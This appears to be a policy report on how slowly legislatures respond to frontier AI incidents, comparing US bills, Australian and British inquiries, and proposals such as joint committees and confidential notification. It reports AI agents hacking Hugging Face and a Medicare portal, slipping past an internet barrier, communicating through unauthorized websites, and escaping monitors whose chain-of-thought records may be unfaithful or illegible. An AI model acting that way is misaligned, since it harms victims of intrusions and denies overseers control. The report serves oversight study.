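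The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office notes that no federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds by any other route. This would discourage ad hoc measures such as the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June, though a president could still cite different grounds for a restriction.

The secretary would have to send four congressional committees a copy of any order and the reasons for it within three days, and a report on the use of the power every six months. Congress could then question an unjustified order while it was still in force, much faster than in its inquiry into OpenAI. But it would have more trouble detecting when the secretary should have issued an order and did not. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the bill does not require the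 secretary to tell Congress about warnings that led to no order. That omission matters when the secretary serves a president who in September called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

The bill also only partly addresses the pacing problem, because the under secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold.

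In November Trahan began reworking the bill. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and require more incident reports, according to a Politico report summarized by Lau and colleagues. It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

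### A review with a deadline

The FRONTIER Act lets a company release a model unless the government stops it. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November to require a government review first. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, access to each covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to do this job.

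According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have 30 days for each review and could get 30 more. A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

Suppose a developer submits a finished model on 1 March 2027 and the review starts that day. The first 30 days end on 31 March. If the NSA finishes on 20 March and recommends better safeguards against misuse for biological weapons, the developer must add them before release, however long that takes. If the NSA has neither finished nor extended the review by 31 March, the developer can release the model on 1 April. An extension moves the deadline to 30 April. If the NSA still hasn't finished by then, the developer can release the model on 1 May without any recommendations to follow, even if testers are still investigating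 a serious problem.

This rule protects companies from an agency that blocks a model by never finishing its review. It also makes the quality of the review depend on the NSA's staffing. If the bill had covered the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in September 2026, the NSA would have had to review at least four at almost the same time. With too few testers, the mandatory review would only delay a release by one or two months. Congress could prevent that by funding enough staff, and would need to know how often the agency missed its deadline.

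A review before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because it began in an internal test. Giving the work to an intelligence agency would also move much of the evidence into classified reports. Members of the intelligence committees could read these, but the public and most other legislators could not.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
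|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | CAISI | New under secretary of commerce | NSA, under Commerce Department rules |
| Outside examination | Voluntary tests | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Mandatory review before release |
| Power over a model | None | Emergency orders lasting 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Release waits up to 60 days, and for any recommended changes |
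| Stage reached by early December 2026 | Approved by House Science Committee | In committee | In committee |

### Anthropic's draft and the objections

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let evaluators work without a license, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. They also objected to a clause overriding some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the clause was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

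The main practical difference is who has to go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company can ask for a hearing within the department, where the secretary must justify the order. Except on constitutional grounds, it cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final one follows. Anthropic's version would require the government to win in court before an order took effect. After the June directive, Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved early. But judges have little experience with the evidence in these cases, and in an emergency even a few days of argument could be too long.

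Others object to the FRONTIER Act from opposite sides. When Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft in June, civil society groups and many Democrats attacked its limits on state laws, while some Republicans said regulation would undermine innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. No bill on its own will settle the concern of Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, who argues that the administration treats model safety as a matter of national security, which favours secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

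### From the June draft to December

The bills by Obernolte and Trahan began as a single discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that they released the 269-page draft on 4 June and that it would have overridden some state laws for three years. The draft would also have given CAISI $300 million over three years, five times as much per year as the bill that the Science Committee approved three weeks later.

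*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. It also reports that 11 bills cleared the Science Committee in July. The committee's own record lists ten, including the CAISI bill, and AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) dates the vote to 25 June. The number 11 probably refers to the whole package. A survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), dates the FRONTIER Act to June, but that was the month of the draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the bill itself to 23 July.

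The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. On 17 September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote of the whole House on a recombined package in December. "It is a frustratingly slow process," he said. A day earlier, 107 House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the pre-election recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson had already said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

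The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, but there is no sign that the hoped-for hearing took place. In late November Obernolte was still aiming to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. If the package does not pass by then, the bills will lapse, along with the Science Committee's unanimous vote.

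Trahan has less reason to hurry than Obernolte, because the Democrats will control both chambers in January. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and its likely next chair, published a framework in October that calls for federal safety standards, continuous testing and independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk. But a stricter bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In the House that means 290 votes if every member votes, so the Democrats would need around 30 Republicans.

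## How long each response took, and whether scrutiny after the event can keep pace

Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law in response. Oversight lag, the time from an event to a legislature's response, has five stages: the incident becomes public, legislators take evidence, they publish findings, they pass a law, and the law begins to apply. A single figure for the lag does not show how long each stage took.

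The table gives the length of each stage in days, as of 5 December 2026. The last four rows cover rules made in advance, so their timelines start with a proposal instead of an event.

| Case | Event to disclosure | Disclosure to evidence | Evidence to findings | Findings or proposal to law | Law to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, US Congress | 0 | 366 | 322 | 102 | About 1,200 |
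| Hugging Face attack, US Senate | 10 | 71 | Unfinished after 66 | Not begun | Not begun |
| Hugging Face attack, House of Commons | 10 | 84 | 36 | Unfinished after 17 | Not begun |
| Medicare breach, Australian Parliament | 97 | At most 33 | At most 57 | Unfinished | Not begun |
| EU AI Act, duties on models | – | – | – | 1,198 | 366 (731 until fines) |
| California SB 53 | – | – | – | About 600 | 94 |
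| Statute for the UK's AISI | – | – | – | Unfinished after more than 850 | Not begun |
| Statute for the US CAISI | – | – | – | Unfinished after 170 | Not begun |

Some of these figures depend on which dates are used. For Boeing, "evidence" means the hearing that made the 2012 simulator test public, and "application" means the rule on safety management systems. OpenAI testified in Australia on a Tuesday in October, and the committee there had published its final report by 2 December, so those two figures are upper limits. The California row starts with SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, and the AISI row starts with the King's Speech of July 2024.

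The length of the delay depends even more on which event it is counted from. The ten days for Hugging Face run from 11 July, when the attack began. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. They got past the company's barrier to the internet 56 days before OpenAI's disclosure. The zero for Boeing similarly understates the delay, because it counts from the crash, which was public immediately, and not from the simulator test, which had stayed secret for almost seven years.

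In the Boeing case, Congress went from the committee's report to a statute in only 102 days, but collecting the evidence and applying the law took far longer. Legislators have held hearings on AI incidents much sooner, although the Senate's figure of 71 days makes its scrutiny look faster than it was, since nobody from OpenAI testified. The Commons committee could report 36 days after its hearing because it examined British policy and did not try to establish what had happened inside OpenAI. For AI, legislating may turn out to be the slow part. Congress still had no clear consensus on the core ideas for a law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December.

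Meanwhile, companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on day 42, counting from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by day 52, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on day 63. When Hawley opened the Senate hearing on day 71, the two companies had released at least five models since the disclosure, and the British report was still seven weeks away.

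### The Medicare breach

In Australia, most of the delay came before legislators knew there was anything to investigate. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, after failing to get unpublished data from another government body. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

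OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of billions of past runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Cybersecurity staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts 84 days from the breach to OpenAI's email instead of 83, probably because it uses the American date for the breach.)

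A joint select committee on AI then sent the prime minister its first recommendations 18 days after the announcement, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). On 10 November the government promised mandatory safety requirements and a new regulator, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports. That was 144 days after the breach, and parliament could not have known about the breach for the first two-thirds of that time. None of the 46 recommendations in the committee's final report changes the law by itself. In September the government had planned to introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

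The breach did little damage. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The case is more useful as evidence about detection, because Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited to understand the facts first, and that it had since learned to notify people even with partial information.

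His explanation covers only the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email. A legal deadline that started at discovery could have shortened that period, but not the 54 days when nobody appears to have known about the breach.

### Who can raise the alarm

Fire-alarm oversight worked for Hugging Face because the company noticed an intruder. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice the breach of its systems, and Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

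Outsiders can sometimes find what a victim misses. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites for unauthorized communication. Researchers and journalists could discover this because the agents left traces on public pages. They would have no such traces to find if an agent misbehaved only on its developer's own computers.

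Employees are then the most likely source, but they have a lot to lose. Former staff told the Commons committee that contracts and financial disincentives can discourage people from speaking up, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

That leaves the developer to investigate, since it has the records and the computers to search them. The week before it testified in Australia, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents, using some 7,000 dedicated processors, according to Information Age. It had notified more than 100 organizations. No committee could carry out such a search. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, many of them undisclosed, according to *Axios* (2026), a summary of the American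 outlet's reporting by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Many of these incidents were probably trivial, but the companies decide which ones legislators hear about.

Even the developer may miss a failure. Krishnan reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that agents do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Research by Anthropic and others has found that this text does not always reflect a model's real motives, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

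The records may also become harder to read. According to Liu, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the senators that researchers had, the year before, seen an OpenAI model reason partly in a form people could not fully understand, and that nobody had a reliable technical solution. If such reasoning spreads, a committee that subpoenas the logs in 2028 may learn less from them than it would today.

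### Harm that nobody can reverse

The argument that scrutiny after the event cannot keep pace has three premises: serious harm can occur or become irreversible within months, scrutiny takes longer than that, and scrutiny helps only once it changes the rules.

The 737 MAX supports the claim about harm, since the second crash came 132 days after the first. The AI cases so far are weaker evidence, because neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Medicare breach is known to have caused serious lasting damage. But threats can grow within weeks. LBC reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. An attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take services offline, though payments continued. AI could therefore plausibly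 do serious and irreversible harm within months, but this has not yet been shown.

Whether a developer can reverse a model's release depends largely on how it released the model. Most leading American models run on computers that the developer or its business partners control, and users reach them over the internet. The developer can withdraw such a model, and in June the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's offline. A committee that reports four months after a release can therefore still help get a dangerous model withdrawn, although it cannot undo what the model did in the meantime.

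Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall the copies, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. If a researcher discovered a dangerous ability in such a model a week after its release, a hearing the next day would do no more to recall the copies than one four months later. Someone therefore has to decide before the release whether the weights are safe to publish. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publishing them.

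Scrutiny after an open release still has some value. Legislators can restrict the next model, prosecute people who misuse the current one, or pay for repairs to vulnerable systems. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model without the developer's permission, so more people can warn of problems. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects cheap open models to spread quickly and become embedded in the British economy. By the time their harms are clear, they may be hard to control, which is the problem Collingridge described.

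### Whether scrutiny is too slow

A complete cycle takes longer than a few months. Of the inquiries in the table, only the MAX inquiry has produced a law, which came 790 days after the first crash. But legislators can take evidence much sooner. In the Nvidia affair, Jensen Huang appeared at one private and one public hearing within a month of the House chairs' first request, though they had threatened him with a subpoena. The Australian committee gave its first advice in less than three weeks.

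Scrutiny looks slower than it is when measured by how many models are released in the meantime. A hearing about a flaw in one model may be out of date once the company replaces that model. Hawley, however, asked when OpenAI had noticed its agents' behaviour and why it had let the tests continue. Those questions concern how the company runs its tests, and the same people may run them in much the same way for several models. A finding about those practices would have stayed relevant through all five September releases.

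Companies can also change their practices before legislators examine them. By the time of the Senate hearing, OpenAI had rewritten its rules for monitoring tests, so senators were asking outsiders about arrangements the company had partly replaced. The subcommittee had reason to question OpenAI about the new rules but could not do so without a witness from the company.

### OpenAI's training pauses

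A company that expects legislators to question it may behave more carefully beforehand, in which case scrutiny would help without changing any rule. OpenAI's two pauses in training are the best available test of this idea.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for doing a task well) on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI also extended automated monitoring to all such training, and to tests involving tools, for models above a certain capability. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing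 as the activity it monitors. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

The other pause began in September, after OpenAI's agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and links it to a research model that had gained limited internet access.

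The timing fits the idea that scrutiny worked. House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions eight days before the August announcement, and Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a halt to AI development a week before it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. The later pause began 11 days after Hawley's letter and ended the day after his hearing.

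But the timing also fits other explanations. OpenAI says it was responding to the Hugging Face attack and to signs that Astra might cross the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety policy. Siddiqui links the company's caution to resignations and public warnings by former researchers, and notes that it was short of computing power. It had even stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. It was also preparing to list its shares, according to The Insider, and investors might punish another public failure. Lawsuits and the European Commission's new power to fine developers were further reasons for care.

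The shortage of computing power is a weak explanation for the August pause, because the shortage came from heavy use of Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released in August. OpenAI's own account is stronger, because the company restricted its research models' internet access immediately after the attack, apparently before the first letter from Congress. Anthropic also suspended some hacking tests and high-risk training in August, after incidents of its own. Its suspension is consistent with a response to either technical problems or criticism, because both companies had similar technical problems and the same critics.

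If OpenAI had mainly feared Congress, it would probably have answered Congress more fully. It had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, two days after House Democrats asked how often its models had exceeded their permissions. It replied on 31 August without giving a count, and Australia heard nothing until September. The questions may have affected training, but they did not make the company disclose this breach promptly.

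The pauses also had a limited effect on releases. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking ability, and launched it within five weeks. The company may have fixed the problems by then, and AISI had tested the model, but OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough to release the model.

Scrutiny can therefore help without changing the rules. A regulator can use powers it already has, as the FAA did when it grounded the MAX, and a company can change course under public criticism. OpenAI might have been less careful if nobody had been watching. But legislators cannot rely on such care, because the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

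### The same test for rules made in advance

Rules made in advance can also come too late. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Some rules are already outdated when an incident occurs. By July, SB 53 had been in force for six months, but its definition of a critical incident did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Legislatures can also postpone rules, as the EU did with its high-risk duties and Congress with the deadline for modern crew alerts on the 737.

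Australia considered acting early and decided against it. In late 2024, a Senate committee that had spent eight months studying AI recommended a law requiring stricter testing and transparency from developers of general-purpose models, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. The government had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but it dropped them in December 2025 and relied on existing laws, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The Medicare breach came six months later. The guardrails might not have prevented it, because the agent was running in a foreign company's internal evaluation, and laws elsewhere have handled such tests badly.

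A rule can also change a company's documents without changing its conduct much. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks under the California and EU laws. It covers some risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that they evade oversight. OpenAI had this document before the attack, but later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every test and training run in which models used tools.

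Advance rules have one great advantage in speed, because a legislature goes through the delay of making the law once, and a good law then applies to every later incident. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an incident that meets the definition, whether or not any committee is sitting. The EU benefited similarly after July. The Commission gained its powers 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure and sent its first formal requests for information on day 34 or 39, depending on the account. Either date is more than a month before the Senate hearing. Those powers had taken more than five years to prepare.

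The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* argues that Britain cannot wait until the risks become reality. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in a law firm's commentary on the committee's proposals (*AI & Human Rights*), point out that an act would take time to draft and implement, so it could not deal with immediate risks. Developers would keep updating their systems while Parliament debated. Even if Parliament started today, it would still need hearings on whatever went wrong before the act applied.

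### The case for waiting

A legislature that waits can learn what goes wrong before it writes a rule. The AI Kill Switch Act, drafted before OpenAI's disclosure, would probably not have covered the July attack. A drafter who started in August would have known to consider models escaping from tests. The EU's 2021 proposal likewise came just before general-purpose models became important.

Mistaken rules also cost money. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. The committee concludes that safeguards would encourage people to use AI, but a badly chosen safeguard could delay some of that gain. In February 2026 the British government promised to legislate carefully and only where necessary, to avoid stifling innovation, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* (2026). When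 Australia dropped its guardrails, the law professor Niloufer Selvadurai praised it for looking for gaps in existing laws before writing new ones.

Existing protections are sometimes enough. At the Senate hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system quickly tried thousands of password combinations but failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. After the Medicare breach, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who studies existential risk, said governments should first enforce their existing laws against hacking.

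That advice may be of limited use, though. Australian officials at first thought that OpenAI had probably not broken their country's law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that they could not wait years for a complete system of AI governance. He thinks existing American laws may apply to the attack on Hugging Face, but he expects courts to interpret them in confusing ways and would prefer a clear statute.

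Waiting helps only if legislators see the evidence that accumulates in the meantime. By September the companies had plenty of it, but Congress had seen little. A government that chooses to wait therefore has a strong reason to require incident reports immediately, because otherwise it learns only what developers decide to publish.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily a legislature can correct them. In 2020 Congress repealed two provisions on aircraft certification that it had passed two years earlier, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights have spread. An excessive rule can also do lasting harm, which is easy to overlook because people rarely complain about a useful product that never reached them. A year's delay may well produce a better law on hiring software, which a company can withdraw and a court can examine, but the case for waiting is much weaker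 for the release of weights that could help someone build a biological weapon.

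## Proposals to make legislatures faster

Legislatures have had to oversee fast-moving or secret subjects before, and some of the methods they tried could work for AI. Five are worth examining: a permanent specialist committee, confidential notification, technical staff, laws that expire or require a review, and emergency powers that need approval later. They shorten different stages of the delay, and all have a track record, mostly outside AI.

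### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress had to oversee a technology that was new, secret and hard for most members to understand. In 1946 it put the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge and created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether to copy the joint committee, cites scholars who considered it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

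Much of the joint committee's power came from information. The law required the agency to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended this requirement to the Defense Department's atomic work. Senator Stuart Symington sat for years on the Armed Services Committee without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them, and found out after joining the joint committee in 1971.

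The committee also influenced decisions before the agency made them. From 1951 the agency had to submit certain proposals to the committee and wait 30 days before acting, beginning with plans to share secret data with other countries. Congress could block a proposal in that time, but the threat of this was usually enough to sway the agency. When President Eisenhower nominated John McCone to run the agency, the committee's senators questioned McCone until he accepted their view of how to run it.

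Legislation moved faster too. The committee handled every atomic energy bill and sent the same report to both chambers. From 1958 to 1977, only four of its annual bills authorizing the agency's work needed a conference to settle differences between the House and Senate. As a single bill, the 2026 AI package might have gone to eight House committees.

The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, and the Congressional Research Service attributes its later strength to personalities and circumstances as well as its legal powers. An AI committee with the same powers might therefore not be very useful in its first year or two.

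By the 1970s critics thought the committee was working for the industry. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The committee's members had always wanted to expand nuclear power, and Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a hostile history, claims that when they were angry with the agency, it was generally because development was too slow. James Ramey went from the committee's top staff job to a seat on the commission. Chet Holifield, who chaired the committee several times, later lobbied for General Electric. Other members of Congress could not easily challenge the committee because they lacked its secret information and usually saw one finished bill instead of competing ones.

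Congress abolished the joint committee in a law approved on 20 September 1977 (U.S. Congress (1977)) but kept the right to information. The provision reproduced in OpenJurist's *TITLE 42* requires the energy secretary and the nuclear regulator to keep every committee with jurisdiction over them "fully and currently informed". Congress could give several committees the same right over an AI agency, so that no single committee controlled the information. This would sacrifice some speed, because the joint committee was fast partly because it was small and secretive and had almost no rivals, which also made it easy to capture.

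### The AI committees proposed for 2027

None of the current proposals would clearly recreate the atomic committee. In September 2026, two Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján, asked for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Luján's proposed committee would hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate the work of existing committees. Luján did not specify its members or jurisdiction in his letter.

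Senator John Hickenlooper made a similar proposal in November, when Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen were competing to lead the Senate Democrats. Van Hollen's AI plan called for a joint committee of both chambers and mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also wants a joint committee because it sees danger in AI systems that do AI research (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*).

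Leaders of existing committees have resisted the proposed select committee on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first. In the House, incoming Democratic chairs have lobbied against a select committee. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December, and Lau and colleagues report that he has not taken a position.

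Luján replies that his committee would "complement, not displace" the others. That may win over some chairs, but it gives up much of what made the atomic committee fast. If the new committee can only recommend legislation, its bills will still have to go through Commerce, Intelligence and any other committee with a claim to the subject. It could gather evidence faster if the Senate gives it subpoena power and its own staff.

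In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes starting with a temporary commission of public and private members. Baird argues that commissions have built consensus quickly before, citing the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. But Congress did not create that commission until 14 months after the attacks, and its final report took another 20 months. The commission proposed a joint intelligence committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but the Senate left this out of its reforms in October 2004. A commission could help design a new regulator, but it would be too slow to respond to an incident.

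### The House caucus

The House already has a quicker but weaker arrangement. On 19 November 2026, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of members. After a serious incident, the caucus will bring together developers, outside experts and officials to brief members and their staff, according to Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026).

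Seven of the 26 founding members of the AI safety caucus are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus also includes Greg Casar and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

The caucus could arrange a briefing within days, without waiting for a committee chair, and members outside the relevant committees could attend. But it cannot issue a subpoena or send a bill to the floor. After the Hugging Face attack, it might have obtained the briefing that two House members requested in July, but not the logs.

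Luján thinks such groups help members learn but cannot replace a permanent body. Their record supports this view. According to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, earlier working groups and committees on AI produced only basic proposals and road maps. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group formed by Schumer recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion on AI over three years. Hickenlooper said in November that there had not been enough progress since.

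### Confidential notification

The House and Senate intelligence committees, which date from the 1970s, inherited the atomic committee's right to be "fully and currently informed". US law also requires the government to tell them about significant intelligence failures. Before a covert operation begins, the president must normally approve it in writing and notify the committees. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. The committees can object in private or try to cut off funding, but the president does not need their approval.

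A similar rule for AI could require an agency to pass a developer's incident report to a few members of the legislature within 48 hours. Legislators would learn of an event sooner than under California's reporting law, which could leave them waiting about a year. Those members could also see logs that would be unsafe to publish.

The intelligence rules have failed when a president did not want to follow them. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. Members learned of the sales from press reports that November. Congress tightened the law in 1991, but a president who gives no advance notice still need only inform the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase the law does not define. A rule for AI should therefore set a deadline in hours.

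Members who receive secret information may also be unable to use it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, heard about a surveillance programme but could not discuss it with his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate the programme. He put a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope. The public learned of the programme two years later from a newspaper.

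Confidential knowledge can also be a reason to keep the best-informed members out of an inquiry. Republicans dropped the House Intelligence Committee from the Nvidia inquiry's interviews with Jensen Huang, and the committee's chair said that classified material could spill into them, according to IBTimes Australia's *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). In a statement collected by Hendrix and Jackson, Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that its regular intelligence briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to question Huang.

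Letting members bring technical staff with security clearances would reduce these problems, as would requiring the agency to publish a summary of the incident after 30 days unless it gave a written reason for keeping it secret.

A notification rule cannot help until the developer knows about the incident. Ten members of the House wrote in September that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face (FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*).

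### Technical staff

Once legislators have the records, they need people who can analyze them. METR's reviewers needed AI agents to get through OpenAI's transcripts, and few congressional offices could review records that way. Luján wrote in his September letter that AI was outpacing Congress's technical capacity, among other things (MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

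Congress once had an office that studied scientific questions for its committees, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, approved the office's projects. In 1988 the office reported that the software for President Reagan's planned missile defence system might fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it in a war. Most people with the expertise to reach that conclusion worked for the Pentagon or its contractors, so Congress benefited from having its own experts.

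In 1995, while cutting Congress's own budget, the new Republican majority stopped funding the office, which cost roughly $20 million a year. Critics considered it slow, with some justification, since a full study often took more than a year. They also thought it duplicated work done elsewhere, and some conservatives thought it was biased, partly because of its work on missile defence.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has taken over some of this work. The Law Library of Congress's *Parliamentary Oversight of the Executive Branch* (2017) lists it among the offices that support congressional oversight. In 2019 the GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team, which writes long assessments and two-page explainers. The British Parliament has had a Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology since 1989. It is much smaller, and is best known for four-page briefings that outside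 experts review before publication.

These offices can publish faster than the Office of Technology Assessment did because they often write shorter reports. But a short briefing explains what outsiders already know about a technology, so it cannot establish when OpenAI noticed its agents' behaviour. GAO can demand records from federal agencies, but it has no general right to a private developer's logs, and the British office has no investigative powers. Technical staff would therefore shorten the stage between evidence and findings only if a committee got them the evidence.

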